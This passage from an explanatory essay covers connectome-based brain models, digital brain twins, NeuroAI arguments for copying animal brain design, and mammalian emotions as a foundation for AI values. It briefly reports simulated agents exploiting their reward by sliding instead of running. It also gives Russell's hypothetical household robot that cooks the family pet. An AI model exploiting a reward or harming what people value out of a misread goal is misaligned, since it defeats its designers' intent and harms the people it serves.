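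Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Real neurons often fire at rest, and a cell called Phantom seems to trigger feeding by silencing a neuron that was inhibiting the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this. It also missed the role of a cell called Usnea, which matters a great deal for feeding in real flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene that the cell needs to make them. The flies then fed less, as they did when the team silenced Usnea entirely.

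The general rules mattered as much as the wiring. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit, and the team assumed it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%. By contrast, making every synapse 30% stronger or weaker lowered overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%.

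The results are strong evidence that wiring and a few crude rules can explain some reflexes. But feeding and antennal grooming use short, well-studied pathways from a sense organ to a movement. Even the strongest simulated taste of sugar activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model. Nobody has shown that the rest of the model would work correctly during courtship or a long search for food.

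### Letting a task fill in the gaps

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and used a computer to search for the values the map leaves out. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. These types repeat across the visual field, so the model has more than 45,000 neurons but only 734 adjustable numbers, a reduction that isn't possible for the worm.

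The team trained those numbers the way engineers train an artificial neural network. They had the model estimate how things were moving in video clips and adjusted the numbers to reduce its errors. They did not train it on recordings from flies. The simulated neurons nevertheless agreed well with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the cells known to detect the direction of motion in real flies came to do so in the model.

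The wiring and the task together therefore determined a lot that neither would have determined alone. However, the team trained 50 versions of the model, and the results varied. In some versions, certain cells responded most strongly to the wrong stimuli, even though the network as a whole could still detect motion. The versions that did the task best tended to be more like the fly.

This method requires engineers to specify the task. Motion detection is an obvious task for a visual system, but nobody can state the task of most of the human cortex precisely enough to train a model on it. Anyone who could do so for the whole brain would already have much of the theory of intelligence that brute-force emulation is meant to make unnecessary.

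### The virtual fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, stopping to clean its antennae and eating a piece of banana, with a display of flickering neurons beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems then explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Five people built the system, including Philip Shiu, who led the work on the whole-brain model. They connected that model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and sends commands back to the body.

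| What the viewer sees | What produces it |
|---|---|
| The fly starts to groom or feed | Neurons in the connectome model |
| The fly turns or speeds up | Neurons in the connectome model, through a conversion chosen by hand |
| The legs step and brush the antennae | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| The visual neurons flicker | A version of Lappalainen's model, with little effect on behaviour |

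In a fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, where about 15,000 more neurons turn them into leg movements. Eon Systems used only a handful of the descending neurons and none of the nerve cord neurons. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for a study of steering, but the engine here corresponds to a large part of the fly's nervous system, which engineers had replaced with something else.

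The fullest criticism comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in routines for walking and grooming will hide the faults of whatever brain controls it. A noisy or badly timed signal still produces a neat step, and even a random-number generator could appear to act like a fly. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants evidence from inside the model instead, such as whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

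Other critics added that a short list of instructions (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their virtual fly doing something similar without a connectome.

Eon conceded most of this in its write-up. It called the visual activity "decorative", said that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and warned readers not to take the results as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. In *The Verge*, Andregg defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. But by that definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

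The critics are right that the video is not evidence of an upload. It also adds almost nothing to the evidence for the structure-to-function claim, because the connectome supplied only the feeding and grooming circuits, which Shiu's team had already tested more carefully. Eon could have learned more by shuffling the wiring, as that team did, and checking whether the fly still reached the banana, but its write-up reports no such test. The engineering may still prove useful, since researchers could use the same body to compare different brain models on the same behaviour.

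In 2014 a Lego robot running a much-simplified version of a worm's wiring stopped when it came near a wall. News outlets reported that scientists had put a worm's mind into the robot, but a few lines of ordinary code could also have made it stop.

### Many settings fit the same wiring

Both the worm and the fly models face a problem that a better map would not solve, because different synapse strengths can produce the same activity in the same wiring diagram. Suppose that neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and ten from neuron B. In one model, every synapse has a strength of 1. In another, A's synapses have a strength of 2 and B's have a strength of 0. If A and B always fire together, C receives 20 units of input in both models. If A fires alone, C receives 10 units in the first model and 20 in the second.

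A modeller who picks the wrong version will not notice until the animal meets a situation in which A fires without B. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that recording an animal during its normal behaviour is often not enough. They want experimenters to switch individual neurons on and off and measure the effects on the others, which would show how neurons influence each other as well as how they are connected.

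The best-known demonstration concerns a circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a version with three model neurons. They kept the connections the same and tried about 20 million combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Some 450,000, or about 2%, produced a realistic rhythm. The wiring was therefore compatible with many wrong behaviours, and even a realistic rhythm did not show which settings the animal used. Circuits with the same rhythm under normal conditions may still respond very differently to a drug or a change in temperature.

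More recent theory is more encouraging. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons researchers would have to record to determine the unknown values. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron properties. They trained the student to imitate the teacher.

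When researchers gave a student network the wiring of a teacher network and trained it only to produce the teacher's output, it succeeded, but its neurons often behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match the recorded activity of a small group of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons usually matched the teacher's too. A student without the teacher's wiring could match the recorded neurons without matching the others. The connectome therefore helped predict the activity of unrecorded neurons, but it was not enough alone.

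The number of recordings the student needed depended mainly on how varied the network's activity was, and much less on how many neurons it had. If the activity of 1,000 neurons consists of ten underlying patterns mixed in different proportions, recording a few tens of the neurons may be enough to work out the activity of the others. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

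The number of neurons that experimenters need to record matters a great deal for larger brains. They can record only about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once, so emulating a mouse would be hopeless if they needed to record most of them. If the number needed depends on how varied the activity is, 1% could be plenty.

There are two reasons for caution. First, recordings of a mouse watching films capture only the activity patterns that films produce, so the settings that matter when it flees from a cat may remain unknown. Second, the student and the teacher follow the same kind of equations, whereas a model of a real brain will have some equations wrong and others missing. If the real animal uses a neuropeptide that the model lacks, training may match the recordings by giving the synapses the wrong strengths. The model would then fail when the amount of the neuropeptide changed.

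### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot keep what it learns

Even with all the right settings, a model whose synapses never change would be right for only one moment. Shiu's model has fixed synapses. Only the voltage of each neuron and the current flowing into it change, and these fade with time constants of 20 and 5 milliseconds respectively. After the neurons have been quiet for 200 milliseconds, their voltages are within about 0.01% of where they started, so the model keeps almost no trace of earlier activity. If it received a thousand electric shocks, one every minute, it would respond to the last as it did to the first.

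A network with fixed connections can hold information for as long as activity keeps circulating in it. It can also learn in a limited sense, as large language models do when they pick up a new task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. But such learning works only if earlier training has set up the connections for it, and the knowledge disappears when the activity stops.

To learn permanently, the model needs rules for changing its synapses. When a fly smells an odour and then receives a shock, neurons that release dopamine weaken the synapses that would have led the fly towards the odour. A simple version of the rule could be:

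new strength = old strength × (1 − 0.3 × odour × dopamine)

Here "odour" and "dopamine" are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Over three shocks paired with the odour, a synapse of strength 1 falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. Neither the odour nor the shock alone changes its strength. The 0.3 is made up for this example. A wiring diagram doesn't show the real value, the time allowed between odour and shock, or how fast the fly forgets, so these have to come from experiments on living animals.

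Shiu's model treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (a related chemical in insects), about 7% of the fly's total, as ordinary excitatory neurons. They can make their targets fire, but unlike real ones, they can't alter a synapse or change how a whole circuit responds. The model therefore can't represent hunger, which makes a real fly's sugar-tasting neurons more sensitive.

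Models that include these mechanisms can learn. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes one from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook that sorts patterns of dots into two categories. It combines small circuits modelled on real ones with the effects of chemicals such as acetylcholine on processing across brain regions. Without being trained on any animal data, it learned the task about as well as laboratory animals had, with the same erratic progress. It also led the team to notice an odd group of neurons that they had overlooked in their own recordings. The team built the model for a single simple task and did not take its connections from a map of a particular brain. Its success suggests that a good account of the rules may matter more for learning than a complete list of synapses.

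### Training a model on recordings instead

Some researchers train an artificial neural network on brain recordings, without copying the wiring, until it can predict how a brain will respond. They call the result a digital twin. Stanford University (2025) describes one for the mouse visual cortex, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films. The network receives the same film as the mouse and predicts the activity of each recorded neuron.

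Earlier models of this kind usually failed on images unlike those in their training data. The mouse twin predicts responses to new kinds of images and videos, and it can infer some anatomical features of the neurons, although nobody gave it that information. Andreas Tolias, the senior author, hopes to run far more experiments on the twin than anyone could on a mouse and then test the most promising results in real brains.

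These results are better than any the structure-to-function approach has achieved in a mammal, but the parts inside the network do not correspond to parts of the brain. In Shiu's model, an experimenter can silence one neuron, see how the behaviour changes, and then do the same in a fly. Deleting a predicted neuron from a typical twin leaves the other predictions unchanged, because the neurons in the twin do not drive each other as they do in the mouse. The twin also models only vision, so it can't simulate a decision to run away, and showing it more films doesn't change it unless someone retrains it.

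Digital twins of the human brain have to use much coarser recordings. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build one, with money from Mark and Mary Stevens and from Clara Wu Tsai. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), ten research campaigns will each add a different area of mental life to a single model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. The team records their brain activity first with a powerful MRI scanner, which shows where it occurs, and then with magnetic field sensors, which show when. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

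An MRI scanner of this type can image the working brain in cubes about a millimetre wide, each containing around 70,000 neurons on average. These are smaller than the 3-millimetre cubes of the 2024 human-scale simulation, but they still leave the behaviour of individual neurons almost entirely undetermined. That matters a lot to anyone who hopes such a model would think as a person does, though it may not matter for the project's stated aims of understanding the brain and improving the treatment of its disorders.

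Other projects have tried this with human data. Meta's TRIBE v2 was trained on brain recordings of many people watching films, listening to speech or reading. IBM's *The brain in the machine* reports that the model can make predictions for new material, and sometimes for people whose data it was not trained on, but that its developers still want experiments to check those predictions. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes how an international team modelled 90 brain regions for each of 6,986 people and adjusted each model until it reproduced that person's scans. These personal models matched the scans 12% better than models of group averages did. Their settings also correlated with the amount of grey matter in different regions, which the team had not used for fitting, but the average correlation was only 0.27.

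Some scientists think the term "digital twin" should mean more than this. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves it for a model that represents one particular brain and is updated with new measurements of that brain. In 2025 another team moved towards this in macaques by continually updating a model with data from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* also mentions an analysis of 149 studies of human digital twins from across medicine, only 18 of which involved twins that were personalised, regularly updated and able to make predictions.

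Regular updates would partly make up for a twin's inability to learn, because the living brain would do the learning and the model would copy the results. That could work well for a patient who returns to the clinic every few months, but not for an AGI, which would have to learn from its own experience with no living brain to copy.

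## The case for copying the design of the mammalian brain

A digital twin has to copy what a living brain has learned, but a mouse learns for itself throughout its life. Some AI researchers want to find out which features of the mouse's brain let it do this and write software with the same features. They first need to know what the parts of the brain do.

### The parts and their probable jobs

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, makes up 82% of a human brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, according to *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024). Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. About 90% of the cortex in primates is neocortex, which has six layers of cells.

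| Part | What it probably does | Which animals have it |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Models the world, predicts and plans | Mammals only |
| Thalamus | Relays signals from the senses to the cortex and between areas of cortex | All vertebrates |
| Basal ganglia | Select actions and learn which ones pay off | All vertebrates |
| Hippocampus | Maps places and stores memories of events | Mammals, with counterparts in other vertebrates |
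| Cerebellum | Times and corrects movements | Nearly all vertebrates |
| Hypothalamus | Tracks hunger, temperature and other needs | All vertebrates |
| Brainstem | Runs breathing and walking, and turns the eyes and head | All vertebrates |

Only the neocortex is specific to mammals. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, split off from the line leading to mammals about half a billion years ago, yet their basal ganglia have much the same connections and chemical messengers as ours. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* concludes that the basic plan of the vertebrate brain already existed at the time of that split. The neocortex evolved from part of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and even lampreys have small areas for vision and movement there. The design of the mammalian brain is therefore mostly that of the vertebrate brain, with an unusual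 top layer. Many of the cell types in that layer also predate mammals. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes related populations of cells in vertebrates whose forebrains look very different.

Scientists have only theories about what the neocortex added. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, proposes that it let mammals try out actions in imagination. On this account, early vertebrates learned much as the simplest program in the zebrafish example did, by raising or lowering the value of an action after seeing its result. A mammal can also estimate the value of an action it has never taken.

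Bennett, an independent researcher, offers a first approximation of what happens in a rat's brain at a fork in a maze. Columns of cells in the frontal cortex make conflicting predictions about which way the rat will go, and the conflict makes it stop. The frontal cortex then activates a sequence of places in the hippocampus, and the sensory cortex produces something like the sights along that route. The basal ganglia react to the imagined route as they would to a real one, so if it ends in food, a burst of dopamine follows and the rat sets off. Bennett does not claim that only mammals can do this.

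Many neuroscientists also think that the neocortex repeats one small circuit thousands of times, and that its areas differ mainly in what they connect to. If they're right, an engineer who worked out that circuit could explain most of the cortex. But Bennett lists several competing theories of what the circuit computes, and a programmer can't copy it without choosing one.

### A gigabyte of instructions

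The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known argument for copying evolved structure. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) begins with how slowly artificial networks learned at the time. One program that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would take nearly four months to ask that many.

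Many animals have little time to learn. Squirrels jump between trees within months of birth, colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some AI researchers concluded that animals must have a much better learning algorithm. Zador argues instead that they are born knowing most of what they need. For example, closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

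Inborn skills have to come through the genome, which is surprisingly small:

- The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each can be one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the total is 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte.
- Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits. Listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. A worm's genome could easily hold a list of the connections among its 302 neurons, but a mammal's genome can only hold rules for growing its connections. These rules can be very short: "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because a genome with no room for details has to carry wiring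 rules that work in many situations.

The arithmetic is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of an animal's ability is inborn, because the genome would also be too small to list the brain's connections if learning set nearly all of them. The argument therefore depends on examples of inborn behavior, such as the burrows and the colts. This kind of evidence is weakest for humans, whose intelligence AGI is supposed to match. Zador describes humans as an outlier because they spend so long learning, and they seem to rely less on inborn skills than any other species. People do have some, such as telling faces apart soon after birth, and Zador thinks these provide a scaffolding that makes later learning fast.

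### What happens when the genome is a neural network

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small network as the genome of a large one. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's imperfect copy, and repeated this hundreds of times.

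The large network recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any further training, using connections generated by a small network, its "genome", that was 322 times smaller. A fully trained network the same size as the large one managed about 98%. When the team shuffled the large network's connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections as well as their typical strengths.

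In these experiments, the bottleneck did not produce the rapid learning that Zador had hoped for in 2019. On a harder task with colour photographs, the rebuilt network started at 76% but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. A network built from a genome evolved on digits also learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started with random connections.

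The results for movement were better. Simulated cheetahs trained from scratch often slid on their chins or backs instead of running, because this earned almost as much reward. Those that began with a compressed genome ran normally and adapted faster when the team made gravity 50% stronger. The bottleneck seems to have filtered out tricks that worked in only one setting, as Zador expected.

But none of these networks had anything like a cortex or basal ganglia. The team produced inborn skill by training, without copying any anatomy. In the 2019 paper, Zador had suggested that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name as "supervised learning" for the training of artificial networks, since it takes the place of both evolution and experience. In a large language model, months of training on text could correspond to evolution, and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt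 could correspond to learning within a lifetime. If that is right, engineers can obtain a good starting structure without studying animal brains.

### Beavers, squirrels and aeroplanes

Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, turned the argument into a research programme in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). They proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. In the embodied version, a robot or virtual animal passes if its behaviour can't be told from the real species'. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, reusing what they had learned at each stage.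 Sarma and colleagues had similar hopes for simulated worms and flies, but the NeuroAI programme does not require biologically detailed neurons.

The authors expected that matching animals' abilities would be most of the work. Vertebrates' senses and movements have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so the authors inferred that it must be a fairly small addition. Zador had argued in 2019 that the gap between a mouse and a person might be smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse, since nobody had found any fundamentally new principle in the human brain.

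They also answered the objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. They argued that AI researchers are trying to match people, whereas aircraft designers are not trying to match birds. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch would study birds closely. Zador went further in an earlier version of the argument, claiming that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could have them all.

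A virtual animal could pass the embodied test even if the system controlling it barely resembled a brain, as the debate over Eon's virtual fly showed. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes comparing internal activity as well. A model would pass if its activity differed from a brain's by no more than individual brains differ from each other. This test would be a good check of whether someone had copied a brain, but it couldn't show that copying was necessary.

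### Crows and octopuses

Crows show that flexible intelligence doesn't require a neocortex, which birds lack. Ravens will turn down a small reward in favour of a tool that gets them a bigger one the next day. New Caledonian crows plan several steps ahead with tools they can't currently see. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a review of 28 areas of cognition in which crows, parrots and primates performed at similar levels. The brains of these birds weigh between 1 and 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

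Bird neurons are small and tightly packed, but this only partly explains the result, since a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Birds also did not simply inherit the same circuits as mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a team that tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits looked alike in birds and mammals, but they formed at different times, in a different order and from different parts of the embryo. A second team found that the birds' circuits were made of different neurons. Birds and mammals probably still inherited some features from a common ancestor, since they share inhibitory neurons and some of the DNA that guides development.

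Güntürkün and colleagues suggest four features that clever birds and clever mammals evolved separately and that may be hard to do without:

- a large number of pallial neurons between the senses and the muscles
- an area that does the job of the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning
- a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information
- groups of neurons that can hold information in mind for a short time

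This supports learning from brains in general, but not copying the mammalian one. An engineer would want to copy the features that crows and apes share, and a cortex with six continuous layers is not one of them. *NSF Workshop Report* mentions layers and columns in the sensory areas of bird brains, so the repeated circuit may be worth copying even if the neocortex as a whole is not. Language models arguably already have versions of two of the four features. They have enormous numbers of units between input and output, and they can refer back to recent text while they work.

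Octopuses cast some doubt on the list. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* points out, yet they use tools, solve problems and sometimes play. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a ferret, according to *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*. It also has a nerve cord in each arm and no pallium. These accounts don't show that octopuses rival apes, so the four features might still matter at the highest level of intelligence. But Mineault and colleagues count cephalopods alongside mammals and birds as especially good at handling unfamiliar situations, one of the abilities the mammalian design is supposed to provide.

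Zador and colleagues admit that the greatest challenge is deciding which details of the brain's circuitry, physics and chemistry to keep. Past successes offer little help with that decision. Convolutional networks, which look for the same visual features everywhere in an image, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex. Reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals respond to reward. In both cases engineers took one idea and ignored nearly everything else about the animal, and Hubel and Wiesel's findings took decades to reach modern machine learning.

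### Mathematical proofs without a cortex

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Three years later, Zador and colleagues reported that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that making existing systems larger would be enough. These systems included large language models, which pass information through their layers in one direction, without the loops found throughout the brain. One component of these models, attention, has a loose precedent in neuroscience.

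By late 2026, language models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic first announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude.

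The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, so it is also a very large piece of software. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement in which two Lean organisations certified the proof a day later. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

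Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI had already used an internal model to settle a different Millennium Prize problem. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, a tiny part of the simulated fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. Quanta also reports that a rival announcement came out 12 hours earlier.

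These results refute the claim that only a brain-like machine could match people at intellectual work, the kind of work that defines AGI. Abstract reasoning, which the NeuroAI researchers expected to be a small final step, came first, and it did not require building an artificial mouse.

A defender of the mammalian design could point out that language models depend on mammalian brains, because they learned from text written by people. That may be why the models didn't need hundreds of millions of years of practice at seeing and moving. But this dependence is no reason to copy the brain, since the text already exists and any developer can train on it.

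### What animals still do better

The case for brain-like designs is much stronger when it rests on efficiency. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments. A child hears something like 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models took in roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child also sees and touches things, and the models learn far more facts. Evolution also gives the child a head start, but that head start has to fit into less than a gigabyte of DNA. Whatever makes children so efficient is therefore compact, which is the best reason to think that researchers could find and use it.

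A more efficient learner would be most useful where data are scarce, such as for rare diseases or robots in unfamiliar homes. It would be less useful for text, which is plentiful. A model that needed vast amounts of text in training can also still learn quickly afterwards, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

Animals also keep learning without a separate training phase, whereas language models have been poor at storing new long-term memories, as GPT-5's score showed. Developers have partly worked around this by letting models write notes and read them later, but notes are a poor substitute for practised skill. In one influential theory, mammals avoid overwriting old learning by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and transferring them gradually to the cortex. It would be sensible to copy this, though the mammalian design may not be necessary, since chickadees, which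 are birds, can keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds.

The difference in energy use is just as large. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 1,000 megawatt-hours would power one for about 5,700 years. Software alone could close only part of this gap, because much of it comes from the brain's hardware, in which most neurons are silent most of the time. If energy were the main concern, a pigeon's brain would be a better one to copy than a mammal's, because its neurons use about a third as much energy.

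The original argument was mainly about physical skill, so mathematical proofs have no bearing on it. But some of its evidence is out of date. In 2019, Zador listed loading a dishwasher among the things no machine could do, and in September 2025 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading one. The robot used a neural network that was trained on demonstrations and not designed to reproduce the brain's anatomy. The video is weak evidence of how the robot would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen, where adaptability like a squirrel's would be useful.

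Jeff Hawkins, another of the 27 NeuroAI authors, has led one of the longest-running efforts to build AI with a brain-like design. He co-founded the company Numenta in 2005 to study the neocortex and apply what it learned, and its Thousand Brains Project has since become a separate non-profit. The project's software, Monty, consists of modules loosely based on cortical columns. Each module receives input from a small moving sensor, builds a three-dimensional model of an object, and compares its results with those of the other modules. In 2025 the developers reported that Monty could learn household objects from a few views and add new ones without forgetting the old. This is progress on data efficiency and continual learning, but on a narrow task that is far from general intelligence. Monty also leaves out most of what lies beneath the cortex, which Hawkins prefers because he doesn't want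 intelligent machines to have an animal's drives.

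## Mammalian emotions and drives as a basis for AI values

Hawkins would rather build a cortex without the drives people share with other mammals, but Gopal Sarma of Emory University and Nick Hay of the AI company Vicarious think those drives are a good foundation for alignment. They think ordinary AI can provide the intelligence built on top of them.

### Mammalian values, human thought and history

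Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally describe human values as a combination of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Attachment, anger, playfulness and grief are mammalian values, while customs about cooking and eating come mostly from social and cultural history. A child can learn these customs without living through the centuries that produced them, and Sarma and Hay think an AI may be able to do the same.

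If Sarma and Hay are right, designers have to get much less than the whole of human morality right at the start. They imagine an AI with a mammalian core that studies all the world's books, films and news, and gradually fills in the rest. Some present norms might disappear in the process. A family that escapes a war zone can give up habits it needed there, and an AI that ended food shortages might make other customs unnecessary.

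Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts over values are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may just want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would please both. A very capable AI might find similar solutions to disputes between cultures. This will sometimes work, but identifying the underlying motives won't resolve every conflict. Sarma and Hay list territoriality among the shared emotions, and two groups that each want sole control of the same holy site may have identical mammalian motives.

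Mammalian emotions and drives also seem to provide little of what alignment researchers want. Mammals care for their young and their companions, but keeping a promise to a stranger or worrying about people who will be born in 2200 depends much more on thought and culture, which the AI would still have to learn.

### Panksepp's seven systems

The list of mammalian values comes from affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. Its best-known figure, Jaak Panksepp, argued with Lucy Biven that all mammals have seven basic emotional systems. Panksepp wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. The table follows Sarma and Hay's summary.

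| System | What it makes an animal do | Main circuits |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore and search | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Attack a particular threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| FEAR | Freeze, and then often flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal gray |
| LUST | Court and mate | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
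| CARE | Look after its young and others it is attached to | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Suffer when separated, and look for company | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Play-fight, bond and practise skills | Midline thalamus, less precisely known |

The amygdala is a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, and the periaqueductal gray is a small region of the midbrain.

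The systems work together. When a pup loses its mother, PANIC/GRIEF makes the separation painful and SEEKING drives the pup to look for her. CARE makes their reunion pleasant, which strengthens the bond. PLAY is pleasant, while FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF are unpleasant. Some of the other systems can be either. RAGE, for example, usually feels bad but can feel triumphant if the animal wins.

Several of the seven systems in the table share brain regions. The hypothalamus appears in four rows and the periaqueductal gray in three, and LUST and CARE share the ventromedial hypothalamus. The table also gives locations but no algorithms, so a programmer who knows that CARE involves the ventromedial hypothalamus and oxytocin still wouldn't know what code to write.

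### How a better starting assumption helps

Sarma and Hay follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines that aim only to realise human values, begin uncertain about what those values are, and learn about them by watching what people choose. They don't propose that programmers write the values down as a list of rules. One technique for learning values this way is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour, instead of looking for behaviour that earns a given reward as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

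The learner has to start with some assumptions, and it can make serious mistakes before it has learned much. In an example Sarma and Hay take from Russell, a household robot cooks the family pet because it recognizes that the pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it.

Suppose that this robot needs to be 99% sure that a cat is a companion before it settles on that conclusion. (The numbers here are invented.) From time to time, it sees the family do something, such as letting the cat sleep on a bed, that is three times as likely if the cat is a companion as if it has any other role. By Bayes' rule, each such observation triples the odds:

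odds after n observations = starting odds × 3ⁿ

Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. A robot that knows nothing about people might consider 100 roles for the cat equally likely, including food, so the odds of "companion" start at 1 to 99. To be 99% sure, the robot must multiply those odds by at least 99 × 99, or 9,801. Each observation triples the odds, so eight observations multiply them by only 6,561, and the robot needs nine. Another robot assumes that people are mammals with a CARE system, which often leads them to bond with animals they live with. If it starts at 9 to 1, it must multiply the odds by at least 11, which takes three observations.

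| Starting assumption | Starting odds | Observations needed (odds × 3) | Observations needed (odds × 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often love the animals they live with | 9 to 1 | 3 | 26 |
| All 100 roles are equally likely | 1 to 99 | 9 | 97 |
| People keep animals to eat them | 1 to 999 | 11 | 121 |

The last column is for weaker clues, such as the family feeding the cat, since farmers also feed animals they plan to eat. A good starting assumption saves many more observations when each one is less informative. The bottom row shows that a robot that starts with a confident mistake learns more slowly than one that starts with no idea. If it gave "companion" odds of zero, no amount of evidence would raise them.

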